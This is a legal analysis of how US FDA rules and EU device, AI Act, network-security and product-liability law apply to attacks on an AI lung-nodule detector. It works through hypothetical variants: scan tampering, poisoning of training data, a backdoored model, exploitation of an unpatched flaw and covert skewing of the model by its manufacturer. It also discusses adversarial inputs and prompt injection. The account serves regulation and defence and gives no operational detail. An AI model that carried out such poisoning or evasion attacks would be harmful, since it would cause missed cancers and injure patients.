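Congress added section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It applies to any company that asks the FDA to clear or approve a "cyber device". To qualify as one, a device must include software that the company validated, installed or authorised, be able to connect to the internet, and have technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

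A nodule detector on a hospital server qualifies. The FDA's main security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), applies the second feature to any device that could connect to the internet, intentionally or not, and a USB port is enough. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid section 524B by telling hospitals to keep the tool offline.

The table separates what the statute requires from what the FDA recommends.

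| Binding duty under section 524B | Non-binding FDA recommendation |
|---|---|
| Submit a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after sale in a reasonable time, including procedures for disclosing them | Name the people responsible, the sources they will monitor and the timeline for patches |
| Maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | Document a threat model, a risk assessment, the security design and the test results |
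| Offer patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a reasonably justified regular cycle | Set the length of the cycle according to the risk to patients and to connected devices |
| Offer patches as soon as possible, outside the regular cycle, for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks | Prepare in advance to test and distribute patches quickly |
| Provide a software bill of materials | Make it machine-readable, share it with users and state when support for each component ends |

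The FDA calls a risk uncontrolled when the risk of patient harm remains unacceptable despite the safeguards in place. A flaw that let an outsider suppress a detector's findings would very likely qualify. The statute requires a patch "as soon as possible" but sets no number of days. A manufacturer in variant C that knew of such a flaw and released no patch for a year would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

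The manufacturer's patching duties end once it makes the patch available. If the hospital never installed the patch, the manufacturer may have done everything section 524B requires, even though the patient was still harmed.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including commercial and open-source ones. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, the manufacturer and the hospital can check the list to see whether the tool uses that library. The list is much less useful in variant B, because a set of training scans is not software and the statute doesn't mention data. Whether a manufacturer has to list a pre-trained model is less clear, and even a list that named the model wouldn't show what the supplier had trained it on.

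The FDA can refuse to clear a device with poor security. It gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. If the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate evidence, the agency would probably refuse clearance because the software was not equivalent to the older product it is compared with. After sale, a manufacturer that fails to patch a device or maintain secure processes commits a prohibited act, and the government can take the manufacturer to court. The government can also bring a fraud claim if it paid for insecure devices. Illumina settled such a claim over its gene sequencers in 2025.

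### What the February 2026 guidance recommends

The FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, the day after a new quality management regulation took effect. The regulation is binding and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to validate their software and manage risk throughout design and production. The guidance describes how they might do this for cybersecurity.

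The FDA recommends that manufacturers start with threat modelling, working out how someone could attack the device and what would stop them. It suggests assuming that hospital networks are hostile and that an adversary can alter, drop or replay the data on them. Mirsky and colleagues did something close to this in a real hospital, so a manufacturer that followed the advice would have considered variant A. The threat model should also cover risks from suppliers, since poisoned data could reach the tool through them in variant B.

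The manufacturer then rates each risk by how easily someone could exploit it. The FDA doesn't ask for a probability, because past incidents are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. It also says manufacturers should treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities or weak controls as "reasonably foreseeable". The FDA was writing about engineering, not tort law, but a patient's lawyer would quote the phrase against a manufacturer that called the attack unforeseeable.

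The recommended safeguards include integrity controls. A device should verify that nobody has altered incoming data in storage or in transit, and should reject any software update without a valid cryptographic signature. The first check would detect that the nodule had been erased in variant A, provided the scanner had signed the original scan. The second would stop an intruder in variant C from installing a doctored model as a fake update. In variant B, the manufacturer signs the poisoned model, so the signature is valid. The FDA acknowledges a related limit, which is that cryptographic checks can show that data is intact but not that it is correct.

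The FDA recommends testing the software by feeding it malformed inputs (fuzz testing), scanning it for known flaws, analysing its code and having people try to break in (penetration testing). It also recommends that manufacturers state how independent the testers were from the designers and repeat the tests after release, for example once a year. These tests find weaknesses in software and networks, so a poisoned model could pass all of them.

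The guidance also recommends that devices record events such as login attempts and configuration changes, that the logs be stored off the device, and that the labelling explain how investigators can use them. In variant C, the logs might show that someone changed the tool's settings a week before the scan. In variant B, they would probably contain nothing unusual, because the attack ended before the hospital bought the tool. In variant A, the useful logs are the archive's, which this guidance may not cover.

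Manufacturers should also track what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took and, if known, how long hospitals took to install it. Lawyers in a US lawsuit can usually demand such records, and a patient in variant C could use them to work out which party caused the delay.

### Threats specific to AI

The general guidance applies to AI devices but barely covers attacks on the model itself. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, announced in January 2025, addresses these attacks. The draft lists data poisoning, model evasion (using adversarial inputs to cause a wrong answer), theft of the model or its data, overfitting, deliberately introduced bias (including through backdoors) and gradual shifts in performance. It does not list prompt injection.

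The FDA suggests guarding against poisoning by validating and cleaning the training data, looking for anomalies and using cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if a file changes. Hashes would reveal changes made to the training scans after the manufacturer had collected them, but they would not expose the insider described by Abtahi and colleagues, because the manufacturer would hash the insider's bad images along with the rest. For evasion, the FDA suggests checking inputs and training the model on adversarial examples. It warns that such training can make the model less accurate, so a manufacturer may have to accept a few more missed nodules on ordinary scans to gain some protection against a rare attack.

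The most useful precaution against poisoning may be the draft's advice on reporting performance, which is separate from its advice on security. The FDA recommends reporting a model's performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, and suggests that data from at least three separate US sites may be appropriate. Poisoning that made a tool miss cancers in one demographic group could show up in these results. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA doesn't ask for enough patients in it to give a statistically reliable result, so a modest drop in a small group could easily be mistaken for chance.

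Neither the draft guidance nor the final version will be legally binding. In fiscal 2026 the draft was on what MedTech Dive called a B-list of guidance that the FDA would finish only if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in October 2026, but that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the following twelve months.

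In the meantime, manufacturers can also use CR515:2025, a report on security problems specific to machine learning from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the report describes 15 types of threat, including poisoning, evasion, tampering with a model's output and compromised machine-learning libraries. The FDA has recognised the report, so manufacturers can cite it in their applications, but using it is voluntary.

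Manufacturers may have less freedom to ignore the draft than "voluntary" suggests. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about poisoning and data management, even for products whose only connection is a USB port, but it gives no count. If its impression is right, a company that ignores the draft can expect to answer much the same questions before the FDA clears its tool.

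FDA regulation of generative models is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper creates no duties. Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on these devices during fiscal 2027. Until then, a manufacturer that sells a vision-language model for reading scans must work out from general principles how much protection against prompt injection the FDA expects.

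### Reports, corrections and recalls

Federal regulations require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain problems after sale. "Hospital" here includes outpatient imaging centres but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to do so if it happened again | 30 calendar days | FDA |
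| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days | FDA |
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days | FDA and manufacturer |
| Hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
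| Manufacturer | A correction or removal that it begins in order to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after it begins | FDA |

The deadlines for reporting deaths, injuries and malfunctions run from the day the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. Hospitals may report malfunctions that have hurt nobody, but they don't have to.

A recalled device can stay in use, and for software a recall often means installing a corrected version. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The FDA can also warn hospitals directly, as it did about Contec patient monitors in 2025.

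Many security patches are never reported to the FDA. A routine patch doesn't count as reducing a risk to health, so the manufacturer only has to record why it didn't report it. Even for an uncontrolled risk, the FDA said in 2016 guidance that it would not insist on a report if there were no known deaths or serious harm and the manufacturer told its customers within 30 days, fixed the flaw within 60 days, and belonged to an organisation that shares information about threats. This encourages quick repairs, but it also means that a patient's lawyer who finds nothing in the FDA's public records can't conclude that the tool had no serious flaw.

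### Whether an undetected manipulation would be reported

The hospital's duty to report applies whether or not it knows about an attack. In variant B, suppose a doctor compares the old scan with the new one after fourteen months, sees the missed nodule and notices that the tool had marked nothing. If the delay led to a serious injury and the tool may have contributed, the hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer.

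The hospital may well never make that report, because it is likely to treat the case as a radiologist's mistake. A single miss is also weak evidence of a malfunction, which means a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. A manufacturer that receives one such report would probably file it with the other known misses, and would need dozens from several hospitals before the pattern looked strange.

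In variant A, nobody has a reason to report the tool, because it read the altered image correctly. In variant D, the manufacturer knows about the manipulation from the start but is very unlikely to report it, because it is secretly skewing its own product. The manufacturer has probably broken another rule, since a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness requires a new FDA review.

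Routine monitoring is more likely than individual reports to expose variants B and D. In the January 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers track a model's performance in use and watch for changes in its input data. It also says that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a process is highly automated. For cleared devices, however, the FDA generally requires a monitoring plan only if it has made one a special control for that type of device. Monitoring is also slow to detect missed cancers, because a later scan or biopsy must first reveal the cancer and someone must then tell the manufacturer.

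### Attacks that exploit no coding flaw

The patching duties are written for vulnerabilities that a programmer can repair. In a footnote to the February guidance, the FDA describes a patch that satisfies section 524B as one that "modifies device code to address a cyber risk". That description fits variant C well. But an adversarial input exploits patterns the model learned in training, so it can work even if the code contains no mistake. The manufacturer could retrain the model, but retraining doesn't reliably remove the weakness, and it is debatable whether changing a model's weights counts as modifying its code.

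The statute itself is less restrictive, since it refers to "vulnerabilities and exploits" without limiting either to errors in code. The FDA meant its draft advice on poisoning and evasion to help manufacturers comply with section 524B, so it appears to think the section covers attacks on models. That seems the better reading, because Congress wanted a reasonable assurance that the whole device is secure. Even so, a manufacturer can't be in breach for failing to release a patch that nobody knows how to write. The more realistic complaint would be that it never assessed the risk or never warned hospitals about it.

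The FDA's February guidance lets manufacturers submit much less documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's architecture, structure and connectivity unchanged. Retraining a nodule detector on new scans could fit that description, even though it gives someone an opportunity to introduce poisoned data. A careful reviewer could still ask about the new data, and the growing number of questions that Hogan Lovells describes suggests that some do.

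### Devices cleared before 2023

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that section 524B doesn't cover applications submitted before 29 March 2023. If the manufacturer later makes a change that needs FDA review, the section applies to the new application. A detector cleared in 2021 and unchanged since then would not be covered. Ordinary security patches generally don't need a new review, so a manufacturer could keep patching an old tool without ever bringing it under section 524B.

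The exemption leaves other FDA requirements in place. Congress expressly preserved the FDA's existing power to ensure that devices are safe and effective, which can include their cybersecurity, even for devices authorised before the section became law. The quality management regulation and the reporting duties apply to both old and new devices. An exempt manufacturer mainly avoids the duties to submit a vulnerability plan, offer patches on a justified schedule and provide a software bill of materials. A hospital with an older tool may therefore have no list of the tool's software components when a flaw in a common library becomes public.

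### What compliance proves in court

A patient who shows that the manufacturer broke section 524B has useful evidence of negligence. Some states treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, though courts disagree about whether breaches of federal device law qualify. The patient must still prove that the breach caused the harm. A manufacturer that never supplied a software bill of materials has broken the law, but the omission harmed the nodule patient only if the list would have led someone to fix the flaw in time.

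Complying with the statute helps the manufacturer's defense but does not guarantee that it will win. US courts usually treat federal safety rules as a minimum, so a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Some states presume that a product that met federal standards was not defective, but the patient can usually rebut the presumption.

FDA guidance carries less weight than the statute. A manufacturer that departs from it does not break the law by doing so, and can try to show that its own method was as good. But the guidance is a detailed public account of what the FDA considered sensible at the time, so a company that skipped threat modelling altogether would have to explain to a jury why it disregarded that advice.

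The value of FDA clearance as evidence is less certain. Traditionally, clearance has shown mainly that a device resembles an older one. In a 2016 case about pelvic mesh, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep evidence of clearance from the jury because it had little bearing on safety and might mislead jurors. Manufacturers of cyber devices now have a better argument for admitting evidence of clearance, since the FDA treats a reasonable assurance of cybersecurity as relevant to clearance and examines evidence of that assurance.

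A patient can dispute the weight of FDA clearance as evidence that the manufacturer took reasonable care. The FDA relies largely on documents and test results that the manufacturer supplies, and it doesn't check compliance with the quality management regulation when it decides whether to clear a device. It also accepts that no device can be completely secure and that safeguards may weaken as attackers find new methods. Clearance in 2024 might be fair evidence that the original design was reasonable, but it is almost no evidence that the manufacturer fixed a flaw discovered in 2026.

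Reports to the FDA are of limited use as evidence. Filing one doesn't mean the manufacturer admits that its device caused the harm, and federal law generally keeps hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits unless whoever made the report knew it was false. The manufacturer's internal records are more promising evidence, particularly those showing when it learned of a flaw and how it responded. They matter just as much for a tool that section 524B doesn't cover. Its manufacturer can argue that no statute required a patching schedule, but a jury could still find that any careful software company would have had one by 2026.

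## European device, AI and network security rules

Before selling a nodule detector in Europe, the manufacturer usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark itself. Unlike the United States, where the FDA reviews such devices before sale, Europe has no central agency for this. Three laws set most of the security duties. The European Medical Devices Regulation (EU MDR) governs the manufacturer, and the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's network security law, covers the hospital's own systems. The AI Act will add duties for both the manufacturer and the hospital, but most of them don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

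### The manufacturer's duties under the EU MDR

Rule 11 of the EU MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. It raises the class to IIb if a decision based on the software could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and to III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. A missed lung cancer can kill, so a literal reading would put the nodule detector in class III. In practice, manufacturers and notified bodies also consider how much the decision depends on the output, and tools that support a radiologist are commonly sold as class IIa or IIb devices. All three classes require assessment by a notified body.

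Some older tools have not yet been through this process. Under the previous rules, manufacturers could classify much diagnostic software as class I and certify it themselves. A transitional provision lets these products stay on sale until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer applied for certification in time and makes no significant change to the design. A European hospital may therefore be using a detector whose security no outside body has examined.

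Annex I of the EU MDR contains three requirements on IT security:

- Section 17.2: the manufacturer must develop software according to the state of the art, and must cover information security in doing so.
- Section 17.4: the manufacturer must specify the hardware, network and security measures that the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access.
- Section 18.8: the device must be protected, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended.

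Section 18.8 clearly covers an unpatched flaw that lets an outsider change the tool's output (variant C). Variant B is harder because the insider was allowed to contribute training data and never broke into the device. A regulator would have to rely on section 17.2 and argue that state-of-the-art development includes checking where training data came from. Variant D involves no intruder, but Article 7 forbids manufacturers from misleading users about a device's performance.

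These provisions are short, and the detail is in MDCG 2019-16, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities. It covers secure design, testing and updates, and describes security as a responsibility that manufacturers share with hospitals. In *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022) point out that the guidance is not binding, and they expect patients to be safer where legislation regulates cybersecurity explicitly than where it leaves this to guidance. That is plausible, although a notified body can use the guidance to question a manufacturer, which will probably answer because it needs the certificate. The EU MDR also has no equivalent of the duty in section 524B to supply a software bill of materials.

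After sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence about how the device performs. It must update a safety report every year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This monitoring could eventually expose a poisoned tool, but only if hospitals tell the manufacturer about missed nodules.

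Under the EU MDR, a malfunction, a deterioration in a device's performance or inadequate information from the manufacturer is a "serious incident" if it led, or could have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an event qualifies must still report it.

### Attacks on models under Article 15

Unlike the EU MDR, the AI Act mentions poisoned data, and its relevant rules apply to AI systems classed as "high-risk". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI-enabled medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, which covers most diagnostic software. Under the Act, the company that develops and sells the system is its "provider", which here is the manufacturer.

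Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, output or performance. Technical measures must, "where appropriate", address data poisoning, model poisoning (corrupting a pre-trained component), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The measures should prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks, and control their effects.

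In Article 15(5), the phrase "where appropriate" qualifies the choice of measures, not the general duty of resilience. For example, a manufacturer has a pre-trained component to protect only if it started from a downloaded model instead of training its detector from scratch, and only a vision-language model needs a defence against written instructions. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a scan is an input designed to make the model err.

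No test can find every backdoor, so a manufacturer could also use the phrase to argue that a particular check was not appropriate because it would not have worked. That argument would be stronger if the manufacturer had recorded it in its risk file before the attack. Article 15(5) doesn't specify how many poisoned images a tool has to withstand or how large a loss of accuracy is tolerable. Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, but Taylor Wessing reported in May 2026 that the necessary ones were not yet in place.

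Article 10 may help more in variant B. It requires manufacturers to document how they collected their data and where it came from, and to check it for errors and biases. A manufacturer that let a contractor's staff add scans without review would struggle to comply.

Article 15(5) is a poor fit for variant D because the manufacturer is not an unauthorised third party with respect to its own product. But Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the manufacturer must state that level in the instructions. A secret change that made the tool miss more nodules would probably break both rules.

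### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

This requirement is modest given the experiments. Physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice, so a warning in the manual would probably achieve little. Hiding the tool's result until the radiologist has recorded a reading might do more, but Article 14 doesn't require this. It requires a second person to confirm the result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd.

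Being able to override the tool does not help in variant A, because the scan itself no longer shows the nodule. An alert that the number of marked nodules had fallen sharply would help detect some attacks on the tool, and Article 14 gives manufacturers a reason to provide one.

### The hospital's duties under Article 26

Article 26 will require the hospital, as deployer, to:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions and take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff do so
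- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as the hospital controls it
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the manufacturer and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the manufacturer
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months

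If a hospital names a radiologist in an overworked department as overseer but allows only a few seconds per scan, it has arguably not given that person the required "support".

The duty on input data offers limited protection against covert manipulation. It concerns whether the data suits the tool's purpose, for example whether the scans have the right slice thickness, and a scan with one nodule erased would still look suitable. The hospital's duty to protect the archive comes mainly from network security and data protection law.

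The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many cancer cases. In the running example, doctors discover the cancer fourteen months after the scan. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could have complied with Article 26 and still destroyed the best evidence of what the tool did on the day of the scan. Rules on medical records may require the hospital to keep the images and the report for years, but they don't necessarily cover the tool's logs.

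Article 26 gives patients few direct rights. It requires deployers to tell people when an AI system is involved in a decision about them, but only if the system is covered by Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A nodule detector is high-risk because it is a medical device, so this duty doesn't apply to it.

### Which duties bind in December 2026

The EU delayed most of these duties in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out the new schedule for high-risk systems. The full timetable, as it affects diagnostic AI, is:

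| Date | What happens under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans and the duty on AI literacy apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for companies that offer general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act generally applies, but without the high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product law can limit the high-risk duties |
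| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

For medical devices, this is a one-year delay from the original date of 2 August 2027. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but that was the Act's general start date.

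Articles 14, 15 and 26 therefore don't yet bind the manufacturer or the hospital. Article 73, on incident reports, is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it very probably has no effect on devices until the postponed rules apply.

The AI Act already requires both the manufacturer and the hospital to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems. Cuatrecasas notes that the amended wording doesn't require any particular person to reach a specific level. A hospital could meet this duty with a short course that covers automation bias. If the detector is built on a general-purpose model, the company behind that model already has duties too, such as giving the manufacturer technical documentation.

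The delay may last much longer for existing tools. Under Article 111(2), a system on the market before August 2028 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the manufacturer can keep selling new copies as long as one unit of the same model was lawfully on the market before that date and the design stays unchanged. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so a hospital using the tool would presumably be exempt from Article 26 too. The Act as first adopted set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which might apply to some public hospitals.

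Manufacturers have a reason to leave an old design unchanged. Rebuilding the model to resist poisoning might count as a significant change in design, and the manufacturer would then have to meet every high-risk requirement at once. An ordinary patch shouldn't count as such a change.

Before the duties begin, the Commission can also use Article 2(13) to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already gives equal or better protection. This would be hard to claim for Article 15(5), because the EU MDR refers to information security and unauthorised access only in general terms. The power does not cover the hospital's duties in Article 26.

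### The proposal to move AI rules into device law

A separate proposal, which the Commission made in December 2025, could change this plan before 2028. It would revise the EU MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests to make device law the main framework for medical AI, and would move both regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 14, 15, 26 and 73 are not among them, as the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

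MedTech Europe supports putting AI requirements into device law because manufacturers would otherwise face overlapping obligations. The complaint has some merit, since the AI Act and device law both require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, and a company might have to describe the same safeguard in different terms for each. MedTech Europe argues that a single set of rules could keep the same standard of safety.

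The TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, some of which act as notified bodies. In September 2026 its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "Sektor-Exit", the removal of medical devices from the AI Act under the pretext of device reform. In December the TÜV-Verband added that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so neither group is neutral.

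The effect on security depends on what the EU writes into device law to replace the AI Act's requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 has already moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must carry the Act's technical requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If the EU did the same for medical devices, manufacturers would still have to address data poisoning, perhaps in a single application. If it relied only on the existing text of Annex I of the EU MDR, the explicit reference to poisoning would disappear.

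The hospital's duties are more likely to be lost than the manufacturer's. The route used for machinery carries over the technical requirements of Articles 8 to 15, but the hospital's duties are in Article 26, a different part of the Act. Device law mostly regulates manufacturers and has few rules for users. Unless the EU adds some, applying the machinery route to medical devices would remove the clearest statement of how a European hospital must supervise diagnostic AI.

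On 6 December 2026 the proposal was still far from being law. The European Parliament's public health committee had voted on it three days earlier. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament had not yet voted, and the Council, which represents the national governments, had not adopted its negotiating position. Until both institutions agree on a text, devices remain in the high-risk regime, which starts on 2 August 2028.

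### Hospital security under NIS 2

The NIS 2 Directive covers healthcare providers with at least 50 staff or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million, which includes nearly every hospital that runs a CT scanner. Large hospitals count as "essential" entities, which face closer supervision. The directive also covers many medical device manufacturers, usually as "important" entities. Governments had to turn the directive into national law by October 2024, but many were late, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

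Article 21 requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate to the risk, including access control, secure maintenance, vulnerability handling, encryption where appropriate, backups, staff training and supplier security. A hospital in variant C that ignored a patch for a year without a good reason would probably be in breach. In variant A, the regulator would look at who could reach the archive and whether the hospital had any way to detect altered scans. The directive doesn't mention digital signatures on images, so a hospital without them could still comply if its other controls were strong.

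The hospital's duty to consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and the quality of its security practices is also relevant to variant B. The hospital can reasonably ask the manufacturer how it vets training data, but it can't inspect the data and would usually have to accept the answer.

Article 20 requires the members of a hospital's management body to approve the security measures, oversee them and attend training. National law must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches of the rules. For essential entities, governments must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though they may exempt public bodies.

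The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, excludes devices that the EU MDR covers. Since September 2026, makers of most connected products have had to report, within 24 hours, any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker of a nodule detector has no such duty. Under the EU MDR, it must report a malfunction that has had serious consequences, or corrective action it takes in the field to reduce a serious risk. An image archive that only stores scans, and so is not a medical device, may have to meet the stricter 24-hour rule.

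### One compromised tool and its reports

Suppose that in variant C the hospital's security staff discover on a Monday morning that an intruder has used a known flaw to suppress the detector's findings. Several reporting duties could follow:

| Who reports | Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | NIS 2 | A significant security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | National cyber response team or authority |
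| Hospital | GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A breach of personal data, including unlawful alteration, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| Hospital | GDPR | A breach likely to create a high risk to people | Without undue delay | The patients affected |
| Hospital | National device law, in countries such as Germany | A suspected serious incident | Without delay in Germany | Device authority |
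| Manufacturer | EU MDR | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for death or unanticipated serious deterioration, or 2 for a serious public health threat | Device authority |
| Manufacturer | EU MDR | Corrective action in the field | Before it begins, unless urgent | Device authority |
| Hospital | AI Act, Article 26 | A serious incident | Immediately, from 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer, then authorities |
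| Manufacturer | AI Act, Article 73 | For devices, only a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, from 2 August 2028 | National authority |

Under NIS 2, a hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident is significant if it could cause severe disruption or considerable damage to other people, and secretly disabling a cancer detector very likely could. The hospital may also have to report to the data protection authority within the same 72 hours, since the intruder could have seen patients' scans or altered the results in their records.

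The EU MDR does not oblige the hospital to tell the manufacturer about the attack, although national law may. Once the manufacturer knows, its own deadline starts. It has to investigate whether the attack harmed anyone and whether other hospitals are exposed, then distribute a patch with a safety notice. It must tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect the investigation.

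Meanwhile, radiologists reread the old scans and find the 8 mm nodule. This is the first evidence of harm to a particular patient, so the manufacturer may have to update its report or file a new one. The patient might learn of the attack through a GDPR notice, but the GDPR requires direct notice only when the breach is likely to create a high risk for the person. Separate liability rules determine whether the patient can use any of these breaches to obtain compensation.

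When the AI Act and NIS 2 were still proposals, Biasin and colleagues asked how the Act would interact with the EU MDR on security, and how to interpret NIS 2 incident reports alongside device reports. Article 73(10) of the AI Act has since removed one overlap by limiting the Act's reports on medical devices to breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, so the manufacturer won't have to report the same missed cancer twice. But if the poisoned tool in variant B mainly missed cancers in one ethnic group, the manufacturer could owe a device report about the injury and an AI Act report about discrimination.

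NIS 2 and the EU MDR still overlap. The hospital reports an attack on its systems under NIS 2, while the manufacturer reports a failure of its device under the MDR, and the two reports go to different authorities on different timetables. NIS 2 requires authorities to cooperate but doesn't provide for every relevant report to go automatically to the device regulator. A response team could therefore treat the event as an intrusion contained to one hospital while the device regulator didn't know that the same flaw existed elsewhere. Biasin and colleagues warn that an attack on a model can cause damage at scale, which makes separate reporting more dangerous for AI than for a single infected computer.

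A large hospital is an essential entity under NIS 2, but hospitals are not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure uses, which covers areas such as road traffic and electricity. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but Article 73(10) removes that ground for reporting for medical devices. An attack that shut down a radiology department through its AI tool would therefore have to be reported under NIS 2 but not under the AI Act.

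The other variants would produce fewer reports. In variant A the hospital should report the intrusion under NIS 2 and the GDPR, but the detector's manufacturer has nothing to report, as in the United States. In variants B and D nobody has broken into the hospital, so the most likely first report is a device report about a missed cancer, if a doctor suspects the tool.

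## Compensation claims in Europe

The EU MDR, the AI Act and NIS 2 set duties for manufacturers and hospitals, but none creates a scheme to compensate injured patients. Patients have to rely mainly on product liability law, which is largely uniform across the EU, or on national rules about medical negligence and patient compensation, which differ widely.

### Old and new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for injuries caused by defective products. It covers products that first reach the EU market or go into use there from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which therefore still applied to every detector in a European hospital on 6 December 2026.

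The new rules should cover a hospital that buys the same detector in January 2027, if courts treat each copy as a separate product, as EU law does with physical goods. It is less clear what happens when many hospitals use one copy on the manufacturer's server. Under the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an old tool can also become a new product if an update changes it substantially. A routine security patch wouldn't normally count, but retraining the model might. This gives manufacturers a second reason, in addition to the one under the AI Act, to leave old designs alone.

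| Issue | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Disputed, especially for standalone software | Yes, including cloud software |
| Flaws that arise after sale | Manufacturer usually not liable | Manufacturer can be liable while it controls the software |
| Access to the manufacturer's records | Depends on national procedure | Court must order disclosure if the claim is plausible |
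| Burden of proof | On the patient | On the patient, with presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut |
| Harm caused partly by a third party | Manufacturer's liability not reduced | Same |
| Final deadline for suing | 10 years after the product's release | 10 years, or 25 if the injury is slow to emerge |

Each country has to write the new directive into its own law by 9 December, and some will be late. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria will very probably miss the deadline. It had only a ministry draft, on which consultation closed on 12 November, and on 4 December the parliament's website still showed no government bill. No such bill is among the headline items in APA-OTS's *Parlament* (2026), the parliament's preview of its last regular sitting day of the year, or in APA-OTS's preview of the day before.

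A patient generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. An Austrian patient might have to rely on the old act for a time, or sue the state for the delay.

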